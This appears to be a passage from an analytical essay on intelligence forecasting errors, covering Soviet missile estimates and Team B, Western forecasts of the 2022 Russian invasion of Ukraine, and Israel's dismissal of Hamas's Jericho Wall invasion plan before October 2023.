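| June 1961 | up to 400 | mid-1964 | 209 | up to +191 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 | mid-1969 | 858 | −458 to −158 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 | −971 to −671 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | mid-1970 | 1,371 | −871 to −571 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 | mid-1975 | 1,601 | −1,101 to −601 |
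| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 | −801 to −401 |

Analysts in the mid-1960s assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent", a force large enough to retaliate after an American attack. In 1964 they wrote that they did not expect Moscow to try to match the number of American launchers and bombers, and they held that view for four more years. Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs for 1970.

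These were mostly errors about Soviet intentions. A country's missile count in six years depends heavily on decisions its leaders have yet to make, and the reasons analysts gave were about what Soviet leaders would want rather than what Soviet factories could produce. The missile gap was partly the same kind of error, since the CIA's talking paper attributes it to expecting a faster programme than Soviet leaders had probably authorised. The table is therefore good evidence that the direction of error changed, but weak evidence about whether Americans thought the Soviets incompetent.

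### Wohlstetter's comparison

In the early 1970s many American critics of defence spending argued that Washington routinely overestimated Soviet forces and built weapons to match its estimates, which drove Moscow to build more. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the claim of routine overestimation in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", a 1974 *Foreign Policy* article. He also thought the phrase "arms race" was misleading, and Gray (1982) later agreed in *Understanding the Arms Race* that it hid as much as it explained.

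Each year from 1962, Secretaries of Defense gave Congress forecasts of how many ICBM launchers, submarine-launched missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would have, usually as a range. Wohlstetter compared 51 of these forecasts with the numbers the Soviet Union later had. In 42 of them, even the top of the range was too low. The midpoint was too high only twice, and the bottom was never too high.

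If each midpoint had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance of two or fewer of the 51 being too high would have been less than one in a trillion. But the misses were not independent, because the same offices forecast the same build-up year after year from the same assumption about deterrence. Much of Wohlstetter's total could be one mistake that officials made in 1962 or 1963 and kept repeating.

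Critics, including Michael Nacht in a 1975 reply to Wohlstetter in the same journal, objected to the period and the sample. The series began in 1962, just after the missile gap had collapsed, so it left out the largest overestimates. It also counted only launchers and bombers. Analysts had expected Soviet missiles to carry several separately aimed warheads sooner than they did, in 1975. In the late 1960s analysts had also raised the possibility of up to 7,000 missile-defence launchers, and the Soviet Union ended up with no more than 100. The missile-defence example is unfair to the analysts, because a 1972 treaty and a 1974 protocol stopped both sides from building more. Another 1972 agreement froze the number of ICBM launchers, and without it the low forecasts might have fallen even further below the actual numbers.

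The critics were right about the period, but Wohlstetter's main point still holds. He set out to disprove the belief that Americans always overestimated the Soviet Union, and 42 forecasts that were too low are enough to do that, though not to show that Americans generally underestimated it. An internal CIA review from 1989, which Garthoff summarises, found the opposite error in later years. In every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986, analysts expected the Soviet Union to modernise its strategic forces faster than it did. They overestimated the initial deployment of 10 out of 17 new or improved weapons and underestimated only one.

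### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s also strengthened critics who thought the CIA was complacent. In 1976 CIA director George Bush agreed to let a group of outsiders with hard-line views see the official analysts' evidence and write a rival estimate. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led the group, which became known as Team B.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) accused the official analysts of relying too much on data from satellites and other technical sources, and of attributing their own reasoning to Soviet leaders. It called this second error, mirror-imaging, "perhaps the single gravest cause" of the analysts' misunderstanding. Americans generally thought that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and that nuclear weapons were therefore useful only as a deterrent. Team B said the official analysts assumed that Soviet leaders agreed and would stop building once they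 had enough weapons to deter an attack. Team B argued that Soviet leaders saw no conflict between deterring a war and preparing to win it. Such leaders would have reason to keep building, and an analyst who expected them to stop would underestimate both their aims and their future forces.

Team B's argument was about Soviet intentions, and its members wrote that they had not tried to judge the Soviets' chances of success. But much of their evidence was about weapons. They thought the scope and vigour of Soviet programmes left little doubt that Moscow wanted superiority. Yarhi-Milo, who studied American and British assessments of adversaries, argues that intelligence agencies tend to infer intentions from weapons because they put their effort into counting weapons. Team B complained about hard data, but it also inferred intentions partly from weapons.

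Team B's specific predictions did badly. Garthoff lists them and finds that the errors all overstated the Soviet threat. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It criticised the official analysts for predicting only a small force of SS-16 mobile missiles, but the Soviet Union deployed none. It had no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to find submarines without sound, and it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, much as analysts had done during the missile gap. At about the time Soviet leaders slowed the growth of military spending, Team B denied that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces.

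Garthoff had drafted estimates for the CIA in the late 1950s, so he had some reason to favour the official side. But he criticizes the official forecasts of the 1960s just as severely, and the bomber count does not depend on his opinions. He also reports that until 1982 the official analysts believed Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, although growth had slowed to about 2 per cent a year from 1976 on.

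Team B was right that the estimates of the 1960s had understated Soviet leaders' ambitions, but its forecasts were less accurate. It is less certain that those leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, and Garthoff knows of no evidence that they did. Kyle Balzer, in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, quotes a Soviet war planner who said after the Cold War that the Kremlin "strove to achieve superiority". The quote supports only part of Team B's case, because a government can want more weapons than its rival without believing it would survive using them.

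### How mirror-imaging could push estimates both ways

Balzer thinks mirror-imaging misled American analysts in both decades. In the 1950s the United States had a large force of long-range bombers and the industry to produce new weapons quickly. Analysts who asked themselves what they would do with a new Soviet bomber or missile concluded that they would build hundreds and aim them at the enemy's homeland. The Soviet Union was poorer and worried more about Europe, so it built fewer long-range weapons than they expected. By the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was arguing that once each side could survive an attack and retaliate, extra weapons gave neither side an advantage. Analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders agreed expected them to stop at a modest force, but the Soviet Union kept building.

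This explanation for the change of direction may be too neat. By the mid-1960s the United States had already chosen to have more than 1,000 ICBMs. An analyst who assumed that the Soviets would copy American practice would have forecast about 1,000 for 1970, much closer to the true 1,371 than the official forecast of 400 to 700. If the analysts were mirror-imaging, they were projecting American theory and ignoring what their own government had done. Mirror-imaging also fits the missile-gap forecasts poorly. Analysts then expected a Soviet build-up larger and faster than the American one, and projecting American plans onto Moscow would not produce that by itself. Worst-case reasoning probably contributed more to those forecasts.

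Mirror-imaging can explain almost any error if a historian may decide afterwards which American habit the analysts projected onto the Soviets. To test the explanation, the historian would have to choose the habit first and then check whether the estimates changed when the habit did. This requires forecasts from many years, so a single surprise is not enough.

The agencies' forecasts also differed widely. In June 1961, the Air Force forecast up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. The Army and Navy forecasts were well below the CIA's and closer to the truth. Because the agencies shared their evidence, missing information cannot explain these differences. The Air Force ran America's bombers and ICBMs and stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, which may have influenced its reading of the evidence. Even so, its forecast in 1964 was too low.

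The series offers little evidence about capability in the strict sense, because so many of the forecasts depended on what Soviet leaders would decide. Missile accuracy is the best exception, because it depends on engineering. It mattered greatly to Americans who feared that a surprise attack could destroy their own missiles in their silos. In the early 1970s American analysts tended to underestimate the accuracy of Soviet missiles. After tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than they had expected, they overestimated it, and they did not discover the mistake until 1983.

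## Forecasts of the Russian and Ukrainian armies in 2022

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. American and British intelligence agencies had been warning of it publicly since late 2021, so intentions matter much less in this case than in the Soviet missile forecasts. Officials and analysts foresaw the attack but overrated Russia's army and underrated Ukraine's in the same forecast.

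### What officials and analysts expected

Many published forecasts predicted a quick Russian victory. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) collects many of them. In November 2021 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published an assessment that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours". In December one analyst told the *New York Times* that Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east within 40 minutes. Two weeks before the invasion, NBC News quoted a prediction that the war could be "basically over in a day or so". Around the same time, the press reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

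Saying that Kyiv "could fall" is weaker than saying it "will fall", and gives no probability. Senator Angus King described a firmer forecast at a Senate hearing on 10 May 2022, saying that officials had explicitly told senators Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. The briefings were closed, so outsiders cannot check the wording.

Russia failed to take Kyiv or win control of the air, and its troops retreated from the capital after a few weeks. That autumn Ukraine drove them back from much of the area around Kharkiv and retook the city of Kherson. Russia did better in the south. According to *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), an article in The National Interest by the political scientist Peter Rutland, Russia held 27 per cent of Ukraine at its peak and still held 18 per cent in October 2024. The forecast of a quick collapse was badly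 wrong, but a forecast that Russia would take and keep a lot of land would have been right.

### Where the forecast went wrong

Equipment and troop counts were fairly accurate. Russia had about 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. But Russia did not send its whole army. One of the most detailed estimates, from late January, put 150,000 to 175,000 Russian troops near the border, with at most 100,000 of them in the strike force. Ukraine's army had about 150,000 soldiers, not counting its air force and navy. Analysts also knew these figures but still expected Russia to overrun at least the east of Ukraine. The historian Hew Strachan, in a foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's report, argues that 175,000 men were too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres.

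Analysts also assumed that Russia could command and supply a large invasion. They were impressed by the reforms that Russia began after fighting poorly in Georgia in 2008, by its big military exercises and by its air campaign in Syria. Russian pilots flew about 9,000 sorties there, but they seldom faced air defences, and Russia used few ground troops. The campaign was therefore weak evidence of how Russia would perform in a land war against a large army.

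In Ukraine, Russian units struggled with supply and failed to keep their communications secure. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) reported that American officials had known about some of the causes, including low morale and a lack of noncommissioned officers, the sergeants who pass on orders and oversee small units. "We knew all of those things existed," said Robert Ashley, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). But his successor, Scott Berrier, told senators that "we did not see" the hollow force or the missing sergeants, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both could be right if the agencies knew of each weakness but did not work out their combined effect. Ashley described a "cascading effect" once the Russians attempted even simple operations.

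Ukraine's preparations received much less attention. After a bloody defeat at Ilovaisk in August 2014, Ukraine brought in conscription, trained noncommissioned officers and reorganised its command. By 2019 it had doubled its number of artillery battalions, which gave it the largest artillery force in Europe after Russia's. New control systems helped cut its artillery's deployment time by 80 per cent. It also bought about 7,000 missiles for its new antitank systems. British instructors who trained Ukrainian troops wrote reports on their work, but officials filed these under defence relations and did not pass them to the people judging Ukraine's readiness.

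Many analysts also doubted that Ukrainians would fight hard, especially in the Russian-speaking east, despite good evidence that they would. American intelligence had seen private polling that suggested strong support for resistance, and people in mostly Russian-speaking Kharkiv were learning to shoot.

### Why the countable parts dominated

Strachan partly blames analysts' heavy reliance on numbers on *The Military Balance*, a yearbook that lists every country's troops and equipment. Generations of analysts have started from its figures because they are exact, and the Cold War never tested how well such figures predict the outcome of a war. Sue Gordon, a former senior intelligence official, also thought analysts may have relied too much on counting Russia's inventory.

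Morale, leadership and corruption are harder to study. Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, points out that foreigners can get little reliable data on them in an authoritarian country. Even good data may not show how well an army will fight, because the effects of these factors depend on the war. Poor morale and leadership did not stop Russia from getting what it wanted in Crimea or Syria.

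*Strange Debacle* (Dougherty, 2022) gives two further reasons why the forecasts were wrong. Pentagon analysts help to plan weapons that will be in service for decades, so they look for lasting strengths and assume that the enemy is competent. They also hesitate to rely on judgments of morale because these can bring them close to racist ideas about national character, which have misled analysts before, as when Americans underestimated Japanese pilots in 1941.

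None of this fully explains the forecast, because Ukraine's new artillery and missiles could be counted too. Analysts also treated intangible factors differently for the two armies. Cohen and O'Brien found that analysts often cited corruption as a Ukrainian weakness but hardly mentioned it in Russia's forces, except as a problem that reform had largely solved. Cohen and O'Brien considered Russia's corruption at least as bad. Analysts also treated Syria as valuable combat experience for Russia but made little of Ukraine's eight years of fighting in its eastern Donbas region, where conditions were much closer to those of the coming war.

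This comes close to a capability discount, since analysts weighed the same trait differently depending on whose army had it. But Cohen and O'Brien support the finding mainly with quotations rather than a count of how often analysts did this. Some of the difference may have been reasonable, because Russia had taken Crimea almost without a fight and beaten Ukrainian forces in 2014 and early 2015.

### The dispute over the experts

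Cohen and O'Brien drew on 181 items published between February 2015 and April 2022, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media. About a quarter came from two British institutes, the Royal United Services Institute and Chatham House. Cohen and O'Brien also held three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials. They concluded that 10 to 20 analysts dominated the public debate and largely agreed with one another.

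Cohen and O'Brien blame the way the small community of analysts worked. Most of its members had studied political science and spent their careers in think tanks, and few were historians or former soldiers. They cited and approved of each other's work. Much of their funding came from the U.S. Department of Defense, which gave them little reason to play down Russia's strength. Nearly all were specialists on Russia, and the two think they had tacitly absorbed Russian doubts about whether Ukraine was a real nation. If so, analysts in 2022 picked up a prejudice from the material they studied, much as Northridge thought American analysts had done with Japan. The report recommends bringing in generalists and other specialists, keeping a record of forecasts, and rewarding open disagreement.

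The study has weaknesses as evidence. Some of its listed sources were published up to two months after the invasion began, so not every item is a forecast. The authors did not score the forecasts or compare them with forecasts of other wars. They had also been publicly criticising these analysts since the first weeks of the war. Rutland notes critics' accusation that the authors want to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine.

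Renz answered their earlier articles a year before the report came out. She denies that specialists on the Russian military generally expected a quick victory. In her account, politicians and pundits portrayed Russia as unstoppable after it seized Crimea in 2014, and ignored specialists who warned against this view. One of those specialists, the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll, wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. Just before the war, others warned that an invasion would be extremely costly and that Russia would have trouble with supply, command and morale.

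The two sides partly disagree about who counts as an expert. Renz means people with Russian-language skills and a record of research on the subject, while Cohen and O'Brien also draw on newspapers and magazines. Many of the warnings Renz cites are compatible with expecting Russia to defeat Ukraine's army quickly and then fail to hold the country. A January 2022 article that Cohen and O'Brien quote took roughly this view, saying that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily but questioning what would bring lasting political gains. Renz makes a good case that specialists knew Russia's weaknesses, but she does not show that many expected Ukraine to hold Kyiv, and she accepts that they underestimated Ukraine.

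Dougherty defends the analysts by arguing that they expected Russia to follow its own doctrine, and it did not. It had no single commander at first, and it sent small units forward without the artillery and infantry they needed. CNAS's *Start with the Political* (2022), by an analyst of the Russian military, traces the failure to Moscow's "inaccurate and chauvinistic assumptions about Ukraine". Cohen and O'Brien reply that a better plan would not have fixed Russia's supply problems or made its armoured columns less exposed to ambush. Dougherty accepts that Russia might have failed even with a sensible plan, though less humiliatingly.

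He thinks, as did the American analysts who forecast Soviet forces in the 1950s, that overestimating an enemy is the safer mistake. That argument works poorly when a forecast compares two armies and the forecaster's government is deciding whether to arm one of them. Overrating Russia made Ukraine look beyond help, and in January 2022 two analysts argued in *Foreign Policy* that more American weapons would be largely irrelevant to the outcome. King thought a better forecast would have brought Ukraine more help sooner. Renz finds this hard to verify, and officials had other reasons to withhold weapons, such as fear that Russia would capture them.

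### Judging the will to fight

Will to fight is the readiness of soldiers, leaders and civilians to keep resisting when it is dangerous and they may lose. It is partly a matter of capability, because an army whose soldiers will run away can do less than its equipment suggests. It also involves intention, as in a president's decision to stay or flee. In a private briefing weeks before the invasion, someone asked American intelligence officials whether President Volodymyr Zelensky would be a Winston Churchill or an Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who fled Kabul in 2021.

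In March 2022 Berrier told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had thought the Ukrainians were not as ready as they should be. "Therefore, I questioned their will to fight," he said, calling this "a bad assessment on my part". He had inferred their will from their preparations, although badly prepared people may still fight hard. In May he said that this had been his own view and that the agencies had never judged that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. According to the Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on 'will to fight' in Afghanistan and Ukraine*, he said the closed briefings had been about capacity to fight, given the forces on each side. But any forecast of how quickly a country will fall includes a guess, stated or not, about how hard its people will resist.

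In 2021 the agencies had made the opposite error over the Afghan army. King said they had expected it to hold out for up to a year, but Kabul fell within days, according to the South China Morning Post's *US spy chiefs defend Russia-Ukraine intelligence, say China even tougher*. At the May hearing Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, would review how the agencies assess an army's will and capacity to fight. She called both "quite challenging" and said the agencies were looking at different methods. Merchant and Lee reported that the review had begun but had no announced timetable.

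Berrier's view had changed by then. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 117-960*, shows that he told senators Ukraine could produce more trained and motivated troops than Russia, despite being about a third of its size. He still expected neither side to break through unless Russia mobilised. Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv four months later, before Russia had mobilised.

There are signs that overconfidence persisted outside the agencies. In January 2023 *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 experts whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory, and Rutland notes that 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher. In an interview quoted in *Why The Experts Keep Getting The Ukraine War Wrong*, O'Brien complained that the same analysts treated tiny Russian advances as signs that Ukraine was about to collapse. The Weekly Sift's *Phillips O'Brien's "War and Power"*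 (2026), a blog review of his later book, finds a similar mistake in the Trump administration's belief that killing Iran's leaders in February 2026 would end that war quickly. These examples involve commentators and politicians, so they are weak evidence about whether intelligence agencies changed their methods.

### Whether familiarity explains the pattern

Western analysts underrated Ukraine's army, which they knew much less well than Russia's. Haines told the Senate that the agencies probably had more insight into the Russian side. Cohen and O'Brien found it practically impossible to name an analyst who had identified as a Ukraine specialist before the invasion, and major think tanks had published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's point of view. Cohen and O'Brien also found that some of the most optimistic commentators were soldiers who had trained Ukrainian troops.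 This is consistent with the idea that contact with an army corrects a low opinion of it, although trainers may also tend to think well of the troops they trained.

Other evidence counts against unfamiliarity as the explanation for these errors. Russia's leaders had much closer ties to Ukraine than Washington did, but they expected hardly any resistance. In December 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Ukrainian commanders themselves thought a Russian invasion would overwhelm their forces. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain why analysts overrated Russia's army, the one they had studied most.

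Several other explanations fit both errors. Russia had more of nearly everything, so anyone who relied on total numbers would have favoured it, however well they knew either army. Russia had also won its recent wars, while Ukraine had lost badly in 2014, and analysts may have relied too heavily on those results, as MacArthur's staff did with the North Koreans. Strachan suspects mirror-imaging, because many analysts expected Russia to open with "shock and awe", the American term for the air assault on Iraq in 2003. This would make analysts overrate an air force that could not do what America's could. Caution would also have raised estimates of Russia, the adversary, but not of Ukraine.

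The 1991 Gulf War helps to distinguish the effects of caution from those of familiarity. American analysts overrated Iraq's forces, although a bias toward the familiar should have made them underrate forces they knew less well than their own. According to Cohen and O'Brien, some professional analysts predicted well over 10,000 American deaths, but Iraqi forces killed 96 Americans in action.

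## Israel's handling of the Hamas invasion plan before October 2023

Early on 7 October 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, broke through Israel's border barrier. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army already had Hamas's plan, whereas analysts in the Korea and Pearl Harbor cases had to work out how the enemy might fight. Fabian writes in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* that over the years the army dismissed Hamas's plans as unrealistic and unfeasible.

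Hamas was more familiar to Israel than China's army was to MacArthur's staff. Israel had fought Hamas several times and could watch its fighters across a fence. But Israel had few spies in Gaza, so it knew much more about Hamas's bases and rockets than about what the group's leaders were discussing.

### Two versions of the plan

Hamas called the plan "The Promise of Judgement Day", according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), which covers an inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. The Israeli army code-named it Jericho Wall. Raad Saad, then head of operations in Hamas's military wing, had turned the ideas of Hamas leaders Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif into a detailed plan. Hamas fighters would overrun the Gaza Division, the army formation that guards the border, and then attack Israeli territory.

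Israeli intelligence first found the plan in 2018. That April, military intelligence described it in a 23-page document, according to IsraelInfo's *"Hamas Is Restrained"*, an October 2026 summary of Israeli press investigations. Under the plan, six battalions totaling about 3,000 fighters would break through the barrier and attack military bases and civilian sites. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, an account of testimony to a later inquiry, describes the 2018 material as more conceptual than later material, though the 2018 material already gave the size of the force.

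In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a more detailed version of the plan. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes it as 40 pages long. The study was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation that works for the Pentagon. The plan called for an attack on a Jewish holiday or a Sabbath. Drones would knock out cameras and communications before fighters attacked bases and kibbutzim, the communal villages near the border. The 2023 attack followed the plan almost exactly and came on a day that was both a Sabbath and a holiday.

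Saad, who wrote the plan, opposed using it. He reportedly argued that Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down, and he lost his post after quarrelling with Sinwar and Deif. An Israeli analyst who thought Hamas would be foolish to carry out the plan would have agreed with him, but Saad does not seem to have doubted that the fighters could do it.

### Who saw it

Many senior officers knew of the plan. The heads of military intelligence and of Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, received briefings in May 2022. In July the Gaza Division's intelligence officer presented it to army leaders under the title "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas" and called such an invasion the gravest threat that Israeli forces faced in defending the country. At a General Staff meeting on 27 July, Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, who was in charge of Southern Command by October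 2023, ordered preparations for a war with Hamas based on the plan. According to Ynetnews, nobody acted on the order.

The army's Operations Directorate held only two discussions of the plan in 2022. That November, Southern Command summarised a conference in a document of roughly 60 pages. One page mentioned the possibility of a large attack above ground, using the word "raid" instead of "invasion". Most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build, and few thought Hamas was about to use it.

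Other people who needed the plan did not know of it before the attack. Herzi Halevi, who had headed military intelligence and Southern Command before becoming the army's chief of staff in January 2023, has said that he learned of it only in late October of that year. Hanauer and Connell cite a former commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, who said that the unit's commander on 7 October did not know of the plan either, although the unit had obtained it.

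Some officers who studied the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israeli intelligence had found its core in 2018. A plan that Hamas had been developing for five years was much better evidence of a serious project than a single document, which might have been a staff exercise. Sources familiar with the testimony told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its senior commanders had known about the 2018 discovery.

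### The worst case that Southern Command planned for

Southern Command planned its defences around reference scenarios, which described the attacks it had to be ready for. The most extreme scenario assumed an attack without warning. *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (Goldenberg, 2025) reports the number of attack routes that Hamas actually had.

| | Crossing points or routes | Attackers |
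|---|---|---|
| Southern Command's worst scenario | 6 to 8 | several dozen |
| Hamas plan found in 2018 | no published figure | about 3,000 |
| Attack of 7 October 2023 | more than 60 | thousands |

If "several dozen" means fewer than 100, the 2018 plan described a force at least 30 times as large as the worst scenario did. The scenario also had at least 52 fewer crossing points than the plan, though this comparison counts routes as crossing points, and the two may not be quite the same.

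The scenario described what Hamas might do without warning, which is not quite the same as estimating its strength. Planners may have assumed that Israel would notice a larger force gathering. They also relied on a $1.5 billion barrier with sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Shin Bet's inquiry concluded that Israel had overestimated the barrier's strength, and during the attack Hamas quickly destroyed the sensors or cut their power. Israel could therefore underestimate what Hamas could do simply by overrating its own defences, which is a different mistake from mirror-imaging or stereotyping.

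Israel also had a low opinion of Hamas's fighters. Amos Harel, a military correspondent whom Hanauer and Connell quote, wrote that senior leaders saw them as "a barefoot militia" that could do little beyond firing inaccurate rockets. This opinion affected what intelligence Israel collected. After Hamas fired 4,300 rockets in 11 days in 2021, the army moved its intelligence effort towards rockets, leaving three people in the Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground units. Unit 8200 reduced its staff on Gaza and stopped collecting there at night and on weekends. It also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort, but the attackers used handheld radios to coordinate on 7 October.

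In the other cases, missing information seems to have contributed to low estimates, but Israel lacked information about Hamas's ground forces partly because it already underestimated them. Officers who thought these forces could do little had no reason to spend money watching them, so they were less likely to find out that they were wrong.

### V.'s warning

In July 2023 a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom the press calls V., reported that several battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were training twice a week, apparently to seize kibbutzim. "This is preparation for the real thing," she wrote. An experienced analyst in the unit, probably V. herself, warned that a day-long exercise resembled what the captured plan described. Border sentries separately reported that fighters were rehearsing attacks on replicas of kibbutzim, observation posts and an Israeli tank.

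The Gaza Division's intelligence officer told V. that this was a "completely imaginary scenario". In a fuller version of the reply, he added that they needed to separate what Hamas was doing for show from what was realistic. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, which refers to V. as W., named the officer in October 2026 as Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror.

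V. tried again in late September or early October. She wrote that Jericho Wall was "an operative, practiced plan" and that Hamas's forces would know how to carry it out "when the order comes". She borrowed the Book of Ezekiel's warning that a lookout must blow a horn when he sees the sword coming. Amidror thought a raid unlikely and put off the discussion until after Sukkot, a week-long festival. Hamas attacked on the holiday that ends the festival. In September 2026 the army confirmed that it had released Amidror from service.

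V.'s reasoning was better than the reply. A written plan shows what its author would like to be able to do, and repeated practice shows that the fighters are learning to do it. She could make this argument without knowing when Hamas would attack, or whether it had decided to. The drills were weak evidence of intention, because armies also train for wars they never start. But practice improves a force even if its leaders ordered it only for show. The suspicion that Hamas was posing was a reason to doubt that an attack was coming, but it didn't justify keeping a low opinion of what the fighters could do.

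The officers who doubted her could point to Hamas's record, which consisted mostly of rocket fire and the use of tunnels. Anyone who weighed that record heavily, whether an officer or a language model, would have rated a mass invasion as unlikely. But the record was misleading because it left out attacks that Hamas had prepared and then called off. Intelligence gathered after the October 2023 attack showed that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice in the previous two years, or three times by the army's count. Shin Bet and military intelligence had not noticed at the time, and the holidays on which Hamas called off an attack had seemed quiet to them.

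Testimony to the later inquiry suggests that few people agreed with V. Only two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Hanauer and Connell suspect that superiors also dismissed some warnings because they came from women. The sentries were nearly all young women in a low-status job, and a commander threatened one with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". Dismissing a warning because of who gave it would lower an estimate of Hamas's capabilities just as effectively as underrating Hamas itself. Bias against women cannot be the only reason, since senior officers also ignored a man with direct access to them.

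### Why the red teams agreed with everyone else

In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams to challenge its own assumptions, first about the violent protests along the fence and then about the wider belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel. At the end of September, with more conclusions due by November, the teams reported that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and was not seeking escalation, which was largely what military intelligence already thought.

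The published testimony does not explain how the teams reached this view. They may have reached it because their task was to decide whether Hamas wanted a war, which they could do without asking whether six battalions could get through the fence. Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts should have played out the captured plan as a war game to test whether Hamas really lacked the ability to carry it out. This might have produced a new estimate of Hamas's capability even if everyone had still believed that Sinwar wanted calm.

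Hamas had also worked hard to mislead Israel about its intentions. In May 2023, while Israel was exchanging fire with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a rival armed group in Gaza, Hamas gave Israel intelligence on the group. Hamas also encouraged protests at the fence so that soldiers would get used to crowds, and its fighters used the protests as cover for planting explosives. Only a few leaders knew of the invasion plan, and they passed orders in person, by courier or over wired telephones. Red teams that reviewed the same reports were likely to be deceived too. Unlike Peng, who had hidden most of his troops in 1950, Hamas let Israel watch its troops train but hid the purpose of the training.

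After the 1973 war, military intelligence created a small Devil's Advocate unit to argue against prevailing assessments. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Its head warned senior officials in writing on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and he presented his case to the head of military intelligence on 27 September. Nobody appears to have acted on his warnings. Hanauer and Connell think the unit's isolation helped it think independently but also made it easy to ignore. Even the unit's head seems to have expected something fairly small, as he later said he had imagined terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts.

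Hanauer and Connell recommend red teams and similar techniques. When they wrote, they knew of no senior officer who had asked for an alternative analysis of Gaza before Halevi did on the morning of the attack. The later testimony about the red teams weakens their case, because the army had already tried this approach and it had failed.

### Capability and intention in the inquiries

In February 2025, the army's inquiry found that the army had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its capabilities. The army's main mistake about intentions was to believe that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. Shin Bet published its own findings days later. It had thought Hamas was mainly trying to stir up violence in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and had expected any major attack to come from several fronts at once. It had also failed to treat the invasion plan as a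 realistic threat.

In November 2025, a committee of former officers led by retired major general Sami Turgeman finished reviewing 25 of the army's internal inquiries. It concluded that the army had enough information to raise an alert, according to *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025). The committee criticised a "lack of engagement" with the Jericho Wall invasion plan. It also found that the General Staff had underestimated Hamas and that military intelligence had failed to track its growing strength. In the year before the war, Hamas had improved its ability to fire heavy rocket barrages, hit observation posts with explosive drones and breach the barrier. Israel could have assessed these improvements without knowing what Sinwar was thinking.

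Israel's underestimation of Hamas's capabilities mattered most in the years before the attack, because it influenced how many troops guarded the border and what information intelligence agencies collected. Its misjudgment of Hamas's intentions mattered most on the last night. Shin Bet had noticed that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards, 45 of them between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. At 3:03 a.m. it warned other security bodies that this might point to an offensive. But Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier without attacking, and officials still believed that it did not want a war.

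Some officials did begin to worry. At 4:30 a.m., Shin Bet head Ronen Bar briefed his deputies, and a team went south to prepare for a possible infiltration, but it was far too small for the attack that followed. The team's size fits the idea that officials who had begun to doubt Hamas's restraint still underestimated its strength. Even at that hour, recognizing that Hamas intended to attack would have helped. Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said that one hour's warning would have let him get his fighters into position. But they would have faced far more than several dozen attackers.

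Whether Israeli officers unduly discounted Hamas's capabilities depends on the date. In 2018, and perhaps in May 2022, an officer could reasonably think the plan described forces that Hamas did not yet have. By the summer of 2023 Hamas had better means of breaching the barrier and its battalions were rehearsing, so an officer who had not raised his estimate was rating Hamas lower than the evidence supported. Contempt for a "barefoot militia" may explain why so many did this. Some may instead have expected the next war to resemble the last one, as MacArthur's staff did in Korea. Hanauer and Connell give some support to this second explanation. According to one former intelligence chief, after Hamas used tunnels heavily in 2014, the army became convinced that any future attack would also come through tunnels.

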